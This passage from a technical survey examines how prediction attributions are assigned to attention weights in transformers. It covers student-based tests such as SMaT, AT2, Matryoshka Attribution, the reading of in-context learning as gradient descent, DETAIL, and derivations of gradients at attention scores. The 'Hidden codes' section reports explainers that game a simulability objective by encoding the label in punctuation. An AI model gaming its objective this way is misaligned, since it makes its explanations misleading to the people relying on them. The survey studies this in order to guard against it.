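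These comparisons also provide little evidence about gradients at attention weights, because the gradient baselines all used gradients at the input and did not include gradient times attention. The students always had to match the teacher's maps using their own attention-based maps, which presumably favours teacher maps that also come from attention. Fernandes and colleagues also left out a step from *Evaluating Explanations* that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, and they suggest that this may explain why their baselines did poorly.

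### The role of sparsemax

Replacing sparsemax with softmax reduced SMaT's correlation on translation quality with 4,200 examples from 0.863 to 0.744, below the 0.772 of a student with no heat maps. Removing the normalisation entirely gave 0.800.

Much of SMaT's benefit may come from letting the student match the heat map with a few of its heads while the rest remain free, rather than from finding the few teacher heads that matter. Averaged attention, which has no learned teacher coefficients, also fell when the normalisation changed, from 0.819 to 0.735. The change can hardly have affected the teacher's map in that case, because all the teacher's heads count equally, but it did affect the student's explainer, which learns its own head coefficients in every condition. With softmax on both sides, learning the teacher's coefficients added only 0.009.

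### Agreement with human highlights

SMaT's heat maps were also fairly plausible, although no human judgements were used to train them. Fernandes and colleagues used a set of film reviews in which annotators had marked the words that justified the label, and measured how well each method ranked marked words above unmarked ones. SMaT scored 0.73, averaged attention 0.68 and gradient times input 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The best single head scored 0.75, but finding it required the annotators' markings.

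For CIFAR-100, three volunteers ranked four heat maps per image by how closely each matched their own explanation, and SMaT came first. On translation errors, SMaT scored about the same as the gradient norm, with 0.66 against 0.67 for source words and 0.60 against 0.59 for translated words.

### Learning the teacher or learning the task

A student can agree more with a teacher just by getting better at the task. The IMDB teacher classified 91% of the students' test reviews correctly, so a student that classified every review correctly would agree with it 91% of the time, even if it had learned nothing about the teacher. This is higher than the agreement achieved with averaged attention and only slightly lower than with SMaT. Most of SMaT's gain could therefore come from heat maps that highlight sentiment words and so help the student learn sentiment faster. To exceed 91%, the SMaT student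 must also have made the same mistakes as the teacher on at least about 1.5% of the reviews, but this is weak evidence that it learned how the teacher works, because almost any model would misclassify some of the reviews.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found direct evidence of this problem in a related test, where a large language model uses explanations to predict another model's outputs. They selected examples so that the other model was wrong on half of them, which means a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task description and the class names, so they must have guessed at least 40% of the other model's mistakes without knowing anything about it. Explanations added little. On IMDB, the predictions matched the correct labels almost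 100% of the time, whatever the prompt contained.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* supports the same conclusion. When a judge model read a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning, its exact-match score for predicting the Llama model's answers to further questions rose by 24.0 points. The same reasoning also raised its score for predicting other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so roughly three quarters of the benefit was not specific to the Llama model.

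Some researchers treat simulability as a kind of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a view on which simulability is the special case of faithfulness where the predictor is a human or a language model. This view holds if any explanation that carries information about the model's outputs counts as faithful, but not under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which requires an accurate account of the reasoning process. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about judging the quality of explanations by simulability alone, especially where the judgement might affect society.

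### Hidden codes

Another risk is that an explainer trained to be useful might simply encode the label in its explanations. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier system by Treviso and Martins that also learned attention-based explanations by maximising simulability. It sometimes highlighted only punctuation or common function words, using them as a code for the label. The student could predict the label from this code without learning anything about the model.

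SMaT is much better protected against explanations that encode the label. Its student sees no heat map at test time, so a code could not reveal the label of a new example, and during training the student already has the teacher's predictions. The explainer also has only one number per head to adjust, which leaves little room for a code. The risk is greater in designs like that of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, where the student also sees explanations at test time. Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" to stop language models from solving the task directly, then tested an "explanation" that only named the class. It beat every real concept-based explanation they tried.

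### One step and one number per head

SMaT differentiates through only one inner step, a severe truncation, because Fernandes and colleagues considered a long inner loop computationally intractable. A meta-gradient of the wrong size, as in the earlier one-parameter example, does little harm when it only tunes coefficients, but truncation could also give it the wrong sign. If a heat map slowed the student down at first but helped it later, a one-step meta-gradient would push down the weights of the heads that produced it. Newer memory-saving methods, such as that of Kemaev and colleagues, should make it practical to check this with more steps.

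The more basic limitation is that SMaT learns one coefficient per head and uses it for every input. After training, the heat map for a new review depends only on these fixed coefficients and the review's queries and keys, with no gradient involved. A coefficient of zero also does not show that the teacher can do without the head. The head might move information that is essential to the prediction even if its attention pattern, averaged over queries, does not help a student.

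Fernandes and colleagues suggest that SMaT could also tune other explainers, including gradient-based ones, if they had adjustable parameters. For instance, it could learn a coefficient for each head's gradient times attention. The heat map would then vary with the gradients for each input, but the coefficients would still reflect what helps a student model.

### Heat maps as hints for a translator

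*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* uses a student to judge attribution methods without trying to improve them, so it needs no meta-gradient. Nourbakhsh and colleagues extracted eight kinds of attribution map from trained translation models and fed each kind to a student learning to translate from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs. They combined each map with the student's attention scores by adding, multiplying, or averaging the two, or replaced the scores with the map. Multiplication in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, worked best.

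On German-to-English translation, the student alone scored 25.8 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. With maps from the teacher's attention, it reached 45.8. Value zeroing, which deletes a token's value vector and measures how much other tokens' representations change, did equally well. Integrated gradients reached 35.4 and gradient times input 33.7. The best gradient method scored 37.7, but it was the only one that used the encoder's last layer rather than the first, so the choice of layer may explain part of the ranking.

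A gain of 20 points is suspiciously large. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the reference translation and also gave them to the student at test time. A map with a column for each word of the translation can reveal its length and some of its word order. They acknowledge that this is an idealised "oracle" setting and say that only the relative scores are meaningful. They also tested random and nearly diagonal maps, and both made the student worse. The original maps must therefore contain real information, but it could be about the translation rather than the teacher. A better control would be a map that depends on the reference but not on the teacher, such as a word alignment from separate software.

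In another version of the experiment, which is closer to a test of faithfulness, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations. For German to English, attention maps raised the BLEU score against those translations from 54.6 to 75.4, and the methods ranked in much the same order. The student still received a map computed from the output it had to predict, so the leak remains.

The most informative experiment explains the ranking. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate small transformer to reproduce each kind of map and checked how often it found the three highest-scoring source words. Across the eight attribution methods, its success correlated with the student's BLEU scores at 0.88 to 0.97. Eight is a small sample, but the pattern held in all three language pairs. This suggests that the better a transformer can reproduce a map, the more that map helps a student. If so,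 student-based tests, including those of SMaT, are inherently biased toward attention over gradients.

The preference does not always hold, because attention sinks can make the maps less useful. In mBART, a larger teacher, attention put high weights on the last source token regardless of the target word. For German to English, adding mBART's attention maps to the student's scores made the student perform slightly worse than using no maps, while value zeroing still added 17 points.

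### Fitting head coefficients to ablations

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* keeps the idea of one coefficient per head but replaces the student with ablations. Its method, AT2, scores how much each earlier piece of text (a token or a sentence) influenced what a language model generated:

score of a source = Σ_h θ_h a_h

Here a_h is the attention that head h pays to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the generated tokens, and θ_h is that head's learned coefficient. To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid about half of the sources, chosen at random, from every head in every layer and recorded how likely the model was to produce the same output. They chose the coefficients that made the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate best with those likelihoods. This took 32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 forward passes. The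 model's responses to ablation supply the target directly, so the method doesn't need to differentiate through any training steps.

AT2's scores were tested on new examples by removing the five highest-scoring sources and checking whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 beat both averaged attention and the size of the gradient at the input tokens. It did about as well as methods that run many ablations for every new example. Averaged attention was especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini, so the coefficients matter. Training them on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training them on the task itself. Scoring a new example took less than half the time of one forward pass, and about an eighth of the time of the backward pass that a gradient needs.

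AT2 is therefore better than SMaT at showing what a model depends on, at least for whole tokens. It is much less informative about a single attention weight, because hiding a token from every head removes all its attention weights at once. A head may also get a large coefficient because it tends to attend to influential tokens, even if those tokens affect the output through other heads.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies almost the same idea to models that reason about images. For each head, it averages the attention from a span of generated text to an image region, which gives 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It then trains an estimator to use these numbers to predict the effect of blocking that region. The training data include only examples the model answered correctly, so the estimator may be less reliable on wrong answers,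 which are often the ones that most need explaining.

### Learning scores through interventions

In Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, the scores come from interventions on the model's own components, such as attention heads and feed-forward networks. The method needs pairs of inputs with different correct answers. Each training step picks a random budget k and turns the current scores S into a mask with values between 0 and 1 that add up to k:

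α_H = σ(S_H + c_k)

where σ is the sigmoid function and c_k is whatever constant makes the total come out right. Each component's output then becomes a blend of α_H parts of what it would normally compute and 1 − α_H parts of what it computed for the other input. If the model no longer favours the original answer, gradient descent adjusts the scores. Because the budget keeps changing, the scores have to produce a good ranking at every size, with each smaller set of components nested inside the larger ones like Russian dolls.

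The method uses ordinary gradients, because the model's parameters stay fixed and no student model is trained. Arora and colleagues prove that if all scores start at zero, one step of plain gradient descent makes them proportional, in expectation, to integrated gradients minus their average over components. These integrated gradients weight the middle of the path more heavily than the ends. Further training can account for how components behave when others are already partly replaced.

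The method ranks first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's leaderboard for locating components, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, but the size of that lead is hard to interpret. The benchmark measures how strongly the model favors the right answer when only the top-ranked components run normally, on a scale where the full model scores 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the reduced models favored the right answer far more strongly than the full model did, probably because they lacked components that weaken that preference. Arora and colleagues point out that the measure has no upper limit, and they add another that gives higher scores to small sets of components that preserve the answer. On that measure, their method beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the type of component.

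Arora and colleagues found that their method's rankings differed from those of weaker gradient methods mainly for feed-forward networks, and much less for attention heads. A gradient that takes little compute may therefore be a reasonable first guide to which heads matter, even if it misjudges other parts of the model.

Like SMaT, the method learns one score per component for a whole dataset. Arora and colleagues propose training a network to produce separate scores for each input. Any learned attribution to individual attention weights would need something similar, because those weights change with every input.

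## Reading attention to examples in a prompt as a gradient step

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the prompt contains several labelled film reviews and then an unlabelled one, the model usually supplies a suitable label. Dai and colleagues explain in-context learning as a hidden form of fine-tuning, in which the value vectors of the examples are "meta-gradients" that attention applies to the model. If they are right, the attention weight on an example has an unusually clear meaning, because it sets how strongly the model applies what it learned from that example.

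### From gradient descent to attention and back

The argument starts from an identity about linear layers, which Dai and colleagues trace back to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀. Suppose the layer takes one gradient step on past inputs x₁ to x_N. By the chain rule, the gradient for example i is an outer product of two vectors, the gradient at the layer's output and the input x_i. (The outer product a bᵀ is a matrix that turns any vector c into a multiplied by the dot product b · c.) Let e_i be the gradient at the output multiplied by −η, where η is the learning rate. The step adds Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ to the matrix, so the trained layer maps a new input x to

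(W₀ + Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ) x = W₀x + Σ_i e_i (x_i · x)

The last term is linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. The past inputs are the keys, the new input is the query, and the error signals e_i are the values. A linear layer trained by gradient descent therefore equals the initial layer plus linear attention over its training data.

For example, a layer with one output starts at W₀ = (0, 0) and trains with η = 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. Its training examples are the input (1, 0) with target 2 and the input (1, 1) with target −1. Both predictions start at 0, so the error signals are 0.2 and −0.1. For a new input (2, 1), the dot products with the two training inputs are 2 and 3. The examples therefore contribute 0.4 and −0.3, and the prediction is 0.1. Updating the matrix to (0.1, −0.1) first and then applying it to the new input gives the same prediction.

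Dai and colleagues run the identity in reverse. They drop the softmax and the scaling from an attention head, and split its output into a sum over the text of the new question (tokens j) and a sum over the examples (tokens i):

Σ_j v_j (k_j · q) + Σ_i v_i (k_i · q) = (W_ZSL + ΔW) q

With no examples in the prompt (the "zero-shot" case), the head would apply W_ZSL = Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ, and the examples add ΔW = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ to it. Each example token contributes its value vector multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. The value vector takes the place of the error signal e_i, so Dai and colleagues call it a meta-gradient, although it involves no learning step.

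### What this would mean for attribution

Under this reading, the attention weight is the coefficient on an example's update. To score an example, one would sum its tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by the attention weight on that token.

An attention head already computes this sum, so the gradient reading reinterprets the numbers without changing them. The earlier caveats about short value vectors and outputs that no later layer uses still apply. The sum runs over tokens, so an example of 20 tokens makes 20 updates, including some for punctuation. The gradient reading would give us a reason to treat these updates as separate lessons from separate examples, but only if the analogy holds in real models.

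### The comparison with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on six text-classification datasets, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They designed the fine-tuning to resemble the theory, so it updated only the matrices that produce keys and values and took one step per example, in prompt order. Some of the similarities they list, such as the same training information and order, therefore follow from the design.

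They first took the test items that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. In-context learning also got 85.56% of these right in the smaller model and 89.39% in the larger one. High figures were likely whatever the mechanism, because in-context learning was right on about 76% of test items overall, averaged over the datasets. On two of the six datasets, in-context learning in the smaller model did slightly worse on the items that fine-tuning had corrected than on the whole test set. The two methods also differed a lot in accuracy. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt.

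They then measured how each attention layer's output at the last token changed when the examples were in the prompt, and how it changed after fine-tuning. The cosine between these two updates is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, compared with about 0 for random updates.

A cosine of 0.2 means an angle of about 78 degrees, with only 4% of the squared length of one update lying along the other. Random updates are also an easy baseline to beat, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two procedures that both make the right label more likely would probably share some direction even if they worked in completely different ways.

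Another of their measures, closer to attribution, compares two rankings of the tokens in the examples. The first is by the attention each token receives during in-context learning. The second comes from fine-tuning and is based on the dot products between the test item's query and the queries recorded for the training tokens. The rank correlations were 0.193 and 0.214, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 60% of token pairs, where chance is 50%. Even if fine-tuning were the right standard, attention would therefore be a poor guide to which tokens the model learned most from.

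Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each step. The theory suggests trying the same with attention, so Dai and colleagues added a decaying sum of earlier value vectors to its output. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average in-context accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the added term also favours recent tokens, which they note was already known to help language models, so the gain only weakly supports the gradient reading.

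### Random updates and untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the cosine measure. Dai and colleagues scaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the zero-shot output. Suppose the zero-shot output is z and the updates are two unrelated random vectors, r and r', each √3 times as long as z. Both new outputs are twice as long as z. After scaling, the two differences point along r − z and r' − z, and the shared −z gives them a cosine of 1/4. Random updates can therefore score higher than either model did. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

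Deutch and colleagues then ran the same comparison on a model with random parameters, which cannot learn in context. Across five datasets, its cosines averaged about 0.09, the same as the trained model's. This is the most damaging result for the experimental case, because it shows that the similarity can arise without in-context learning. The evidence from changes in attention scores is more mixed, since the trained model beat the untrained one on three of the five datasets, by a wide margin on one.

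Deutch and colleagues also point out that during in-context learning, the change at a layer can depend only on the layers below it, whereas in fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on a gradient that comes back from the layers above. They devised a version of fine-tuning without this mismatch, in which each layer learns to predict the next token from its own output. The average cosine rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low, and they could not rule out side effects such as the larger gradients in their version.

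Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "gradient descent" in two ways. Dai and colleagues compare in-context learning with training the transformer itself. Other researchers ask whether a transformer can run gradient descent on a much smaller model, such as a linear regression, that exists only in its activations. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that several groups have shown this for transformers trained on linear regression problems. Ahn and colleagues, for example, showed that the best possible transformer of a simplified kind takes a single gradient step, with the gradient first multiplied by a fixed matrix. Evidence that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning does not count against this narrower claim.

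### The order of the examples

Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas in-context learning is sensitive to order. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) conclude from this that the two cannot be equivalent. They put eight examples in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities of the language model LLaMA-7B varied.

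Deutch and colleagues reply that order does matter when gradient descent is applied to one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. This answers the logical objection but only part of the empirical one, because Shen and colleagues also tested two training methods that can depend on order, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found that in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order than either.

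Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples from its prompt and compared the ten most likely next tokens. The lists from fine-tuning and in-context learning overlapped less than the lists from two different orders of the same prompt. But the fine-tuning ran for 200 epochs, while Dai and colleagues compare in-context learning with a single pass. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, training that long on eight examples or fewer risks overfitting, so this result is weaker evidence against the original claim than the order experiment.

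They argue that the evidence for the narrower claim shows only that a transformer can implement gradient descent, which doesn't establish that a language model does. The theoretical results often use weights that a researcher chose by hand. One such construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are nowhere near that sparse. Other evidence comes from transformers trained on sequences of regression problems, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text.

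The dual form suggests where the order sensitivity comes from. ΔW is a sum, so reordering the examples changes it only if the keys or values change. In a model with several layers they do change, because each example's tokens attend to the examples before them. By the upper layers, the value vector of a token in the fifth example may carry information from the first four, in which case the token's attention weight cannot be read as the coefficient on the fifth example's contribution alone.

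*Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) interprets this as training with a batch size of one, where each gradient depends on earlier examples, and proposes a larger batch. The method runs the model once per example, with only that example and the question in the prompt. At a chosen layer, it averages the attention outputs at the last token and inserts the average into a run without examples. The order of the examples can then no longer affect the prediction, and no example can alter another's keys or values.

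With four examples, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on all five classification tasks. The gains ranged from less than one point on news topics to 26 points on recognising paraphrases, where accuracy rose from 40.5% to 66.9%. On translation, the method did slightly worse than an ordinary prompt. In a separate test on SST-2 with two to five examples, it beat 60% to 90% of the possible orderings of the examples, depending on the model and the number of examples.

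These results show that the method is useful, but they give little support to the gradient interpretation. Averaging several noisy estimates usually helps, whether or not they are gradients. Zhang and colleagues also used 300 labelled items to choose the layer for each task, which gives their method information that an ordinary four-example prompt lacks. Their derivation keeps the linear approximation of attention.

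### Restoring the softmax

Dropping the softmax removes an interaction between examples that matters a great deal for attribution. With softmax, all the attention weights in a row share a denominator, so each example affects the weight on every other. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, removing the first token raises the second token's weight from 0.24 to 0.73, so the second token's supposed update triples although the token itself has not changed. In a gradient step on a batch, removing one example doesn't change the others' updates, apart from any averaging.

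Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, derive a version that keeps the softmax. They use a feature map φ, a function that turns a vector into a longer one, chosen so that exp(k · q) = φ(k) · φ(q). In terms of φ, the numerator of the softmax is a dot product again, and the linear argument goes through. They define a "dual model" f(x) = Wφ(x), separate from the transformer, and give it the loss

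L = −(1/ηD) Σ_i v_i · Wφ(k_i)

The gradient of this loss with respect to W is −(1/ηD) Σ_i v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ. One step with learning rate η therefore adds (1/D) Σ_i v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ to the starting matrix. Applying the updated matrix to φ(q) gives exactly the attention head's output if D is the softmax denominator and the starting matrix holds the contribution of the question's own text.

D is described as a constant in the theorem, but in the proof it is the sum of exp(k · q) over all the tokens, so it depends on the query and on every example. The starting matrix also contains D. Each new query therefore has its own dual model, with its own starting point and loss. That model can't be trained until the query is known, whereas ordinary training produces one model that can answer many queries.

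The loss also has no minimum. It falls when the dual model's outputs point along the value vectors, and making W larger can lower it without limit. The loss comes from the form of attention, and the theorem does not connect it to the task that the examples illustrate. If the pretrained value vectors happen to encode the right labels, a step on this loss will help, but the theorem does not explain why they would encode them. Ren and Liu confirmed the equivalence on a single attention layer trained on linear regression, using 1,200 random features to approximate φ, since an exact φ would need infinitely many.

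The softmax version still supports limited attribution. Within one prompt and one question, D is the same for every token, so the relative sizes of the updates are well defined. Each update is again an attention weight multiplied by a value vector. But the updates don't predict what would happen if an example were removed, because D would then change.

More recent work has made the equivalence more general, but it has also made clearer how little the word "gradient" contributes. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) continues with the feature-map approach and argues that softmax transformers may learn to classify in context by a kernel form of gradient descent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a different route, through the feed-forward network that follows an attention layer. Let A(C, x) be the attention output for a token x with the context C in the prompt, let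 A(x) be the output without it, and let W be the network's first weight matrix. In the simplest case, they show that removing the context and adding

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

to W leaves the network's output unchanged. One can check this by multiplying ΔW by A(x), which returns W times the missing difference. The result holds for softmax attention and even for layers that have no attention at all. In a ten-layer transformer, the outputs of the two versions agreed to about one part in a million, as an algebraic identity should.

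Dherin and colleagues also write the effect of reading the context token by token as a sequence of gradient steps. They acknowledge that this form follows algebraically from adding up successive changes. Any change G to a matrix is a gradient step on a linear loss whose gradient is −G divided by the learning rate. The useful part is G, which here measures how much one more context token changes the attention output. They compare G to a counterfactual intervention, because the model never computes the difference in a single run. Using G for attribution amounts to ablating part of the prompt at one layer.

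In one special case, with linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the implicit update equals a step of gradient descent on a meaningful loss, the squared error of a linear regression. In a transformer trained on such regressions, the implicit updates also stayed closely aligned with those from fine-tuning, even with softmax attention. No comparable result exists for a language model trained on ordinary text. The exact update in such a model also depends on the query, so in general no single change to the weights can replace the context.

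### Scoring whole examples with DETAIL

*DETAIL* (2024) uses the idea of an internal optimiser to score each example in a prompt. It assumes that the model behaves as if it fits a regression to the examples, then fits such a regression outside the model. The inputs are the model's hidden states, taken in a middle layer at the last token before each label, and the targets are the labels. It uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients so that 20 examples can determine thousands of them.

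The score is an influence function, a standard estimate of how the loss on a test item would change if a training example counted for more. It equals

∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

where the gradients are with respect to the regression's coefficients and H is the Hessian of its loss. DETAIL leaves out the usual minus sign, so a high score marks a helpful example. This is close to a true meta-gradient, because it estimates the effect of an example on a fitted model. But the fitted model is the ridge regression, and the attention weights and value vectors do not appear in the formula.

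The validation tests check whether the scores pick out useful and harmful examples. For prompts with 20 examples, removing the high-scoring ones reduced accuracy faster than removing the low-scoring ones in both Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b. Another comparison removed half of the examples according to each method's scores and measured Vicuna-7b's accuracy on 120 test items:

| Dataset | DETAIL | Integrated gradients | Random removal |
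|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 0.747 | 0.658 | 0.654 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.607 | 0.458 | 0.469 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 0.555 | 0.442 | 0.457 |
| AG News (topic) | 0.412 | 0.351 | 0.379 |

DETAIL took 5 to 10 seconds, and integrated gradients took 8 to 20 minutes. Integrated gradients did no better than random removal, although it may have been at a disadvantage because it scores single tokens and the comparison added up those scores for each example. Using DETAIL's scores to reorder the examples also improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

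A further test gave 4 of the 20 examples wrong labels and measured how well each method found them. DETAIL did much better than leaving out one example at a time and measuring the change in the model's loss, which was barely better than chance. This result clearly favours DETAIL for finding bad labels, but it is a reason for caution in using DETAIL to learn what the model depends on. Leaving out an example measures that dependence directly, while a regression on good hidden states can spot a mislabelled review whether or not the language model was relying on it.

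The ridge penalty raises a similar doubt. Its strength was 1 in the removal test and 10⁻⁹ in the search for wrong labels. If the regression described a real process inside the model, one would expect a single value to suit both.

DETAIL's scores also carry over to other models. Scores computed with Vicuna-7b were used to choose which 10 of 20 examples to keep in prompts for GPT-3.5, whose internals were not accessible. Accuracy was on average 17.9 percentage points higher than with a random choice. This suggests that much of the score reflects the quality of the examples, which would be the same for any competent model. An attribution to a particular model's attention should depend on how that model used the examples.

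## The gradient of a prediction with respect to one attention weight

The most direct way to attribute a prediction to an attention weight is to differentiate the prediction with respect to that weight. For a single head, this ordinary gradient is simple enough to derive by hand.

### The derivative at the attention weight

Let f be the prediction to explain, such as the logit of one word. At token i, a head outputs r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and backpropagation gives g, the gradient of f with respect to r_i. This gradient accounts for everything above the head, including the later attention layers and the final matrix.

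Suppose A_ij rises by a tiny amount ε while the other attention weights and value vectors in the layer stay fixed. The head's output then moves by ε v_j, so f changes by ε g · v_j. Dividing by ε gives

∂f/∂A_ij = g · v_j = u_j

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same formula for a training loss. For a loss, the sign has the opposite meaning, because a positive derivative marks a token that makes the prediction worse.

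The attention weight A_ij does not appear in u_j, so gradient times attention multiplies the two to give A_ij u_j. The sum of these products over all tokens is g · r_i, the gradient times input for the head's whole output.

Gradient times attention cannot separate the effect of the attention weight from that of the value vector. Through this one link, the derivative of f with respect to the value vector v_j is A_ij g, and its dot product with v_j is A_ij u_j, the same score that gradient times attention gives the weight. The score therefore applies to the link between the two tokens as a whole.

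### The derivative at the attention score

A softmax can never raise one attention weight alone, because the weights in a row must add up to 1. The model can only change its attention scores. Leaving out the index i, the derivative of the softmax is

∂A_j/∂s_k = A_j (δ_jk − A_k)

where δ_jk is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Raising the score of token k therefore raises its own weight at the rate A_k(1 − A_k) and lowers every other weight at the rate A_j A_k. Multiplying each of these changes by the corresponding u_j and adding them up gives

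∂f/∂s_k = A_k (u_k − ū), where ū = Σ_j A_j u_j

The term ū is the attention-weighted average of the u_j. A higher score for token k helps the prediction only if token k is better for it than the head's current average. Agarwal and colleagues call the difference between u_k and ū an advantage, and reverse its sign because they work with a loss. Gradient descent shifts attention towards tokens with a positive advantage.

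One derivative can be zero for every token when the other is not. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a paper on training very deep transformers, proves that every score gradient is zero if all the value vectors in a row are the same, which makes all the u_j the same too. With u = (2, 2, 2), gradient times attention still gives each token a positive score, because the head's output supports the prediction. The score gradients are zero because that output is the same whichever token the head takes it from.

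Backpropagation also passes the score gradient on to the queries and keys. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses this gradient to trace credit from a chosen output direction back to the parts of the model that set the attention pattern. Because the score gradients in a row always add up to zero, they cannot divide a prediction among the tokens.

### Two ways to remove a token

Suppose a head has three tokens, with attention weights A = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and u = (1, 3, −2). The readout is linear and there are no later layers, so the prediction is the sum of the A_j u_j, which is 1.1.

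| Token | Attention weight | u_j | Gradient times attention | Score gradient | Change if the weight is zeroed | Change if the others are also rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.07 | −0.7 | +0.233 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.38 | −0.6 | −0.475 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.31 | +0.2 | +0.344 |

Gradient times attention ranks token 1 highest. Setting its weight to zero and leaving the others unchanged lowers the prediction by 0.7, from 1.1 to 0.4. But also rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 makes them 0.667 and 0.333, and the prediction rises to 1.333. Token 1 supports the prediction, but less per unit of weight than the weighted average of the other two tokens, which is also why its score gradient is negative.

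The agreement in sign between the last column and the score gradient is no accident. After token j is gone and the rest are rescaled, the prediction is (ū − A_j u_j)/(1 − A_j). Subtracting the original prediction ū leaves

change = −A_j (u_j − ū)/(1 − A_j)

The effect of removal is the score gradient with its sign flipped, divided by the attention that the other tokens held. For token 1, this is 0.07/0.3 = 0.233. The division barely changes the result for a token with a small weight, but for one that holds 99% of the attention, the effect of removal is a hundred times the score gradient in magnitude.

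Neither kind of removal is correct in general. Zeroing a weight after the softmax measures what the link adds to the head's output. Masking the token, by setting its score to minus infinity as language models do for later tokens, makes the softmax rescale the other weights. This is closer to what the head would do if it could not see the token. Anyone comparing an attribution with an ablation should therefore check that both concern the same change. In this example, gradient times attention would match the effect of zeroing perfectly but would have the wrong sign for token 1 when compared with masking.

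These equalities are exact only because the readout is linear. In a full model, g changes as the attention weights change. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces the slopes with differences between two complete runs of the model, one on the original input and one on a reference. If P holds the attention weights and V the value vectors, the change in the head's output is exactly

ΔY = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄

where the bars are averages over the two runs. In the example, removing token 1 leaves the value vectors as they were, so only the last term counts. The three weights change by −0.7, +0.467 and +0.233, which moves the prediction by −0.7, +1.4 and −0.467, a total of +0.233. Most of the effect of removing token 1 thus comes from the extra attention that token 2 receives. To carry credit back through the softmax, *DeltaTrace* also subtracts a weighted average over the row, much like ū, but with weights that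 depend on both runs.

### Integrating from zero attention

A more common remedy for changing slopes is integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for network inputs. The paper's main criticism of the plain gradient is that it can be zero where a function has flattened out, even though moving the input to that point changed the output. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies that average by the change in the input.

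Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply this to attention weights. Let A stand for the attention weights of all the heads in one layer, A_h for those of head h, and F(A) for the model's output as a function of them. The score for each weight in the head is

Attr(A_h) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(tA)/∂A_h dt

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The variable t turns the attention in the layer up from nothing to its actual strength. A computer approximates the integral by a sum over m equally spaced points:

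Attr(A_h) ≈ (A_h / m) ⊙ Σ_k ∂F((k/m)A)/∂A_h, for k = 1 to m

Hao and colleagues use 20 steps, so each layer takes 20 forward and backward passes, whereas gradient times attention needs only one forward and backward pass for all layers. Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations when attributing predictions to inputs.

With the linear readout above, the gradient is the same all along the path, so integration gives the same scores as gradient times attention. If the prediction is instead the square of the earlier sum, 1.1² = 1.21, each weight's gradient is multiplied by 2 × 1.1. Gradient times attention then gives (1.54, 1.32, −0.44), which adds up to 2.42, twice the prediction. Along the path, the gradient grows linearly from zero, so its average is half its final value. Integrated gradients therefore gives (0.77, 0.66, −0.22), which adds up to the prediction,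 1.21.

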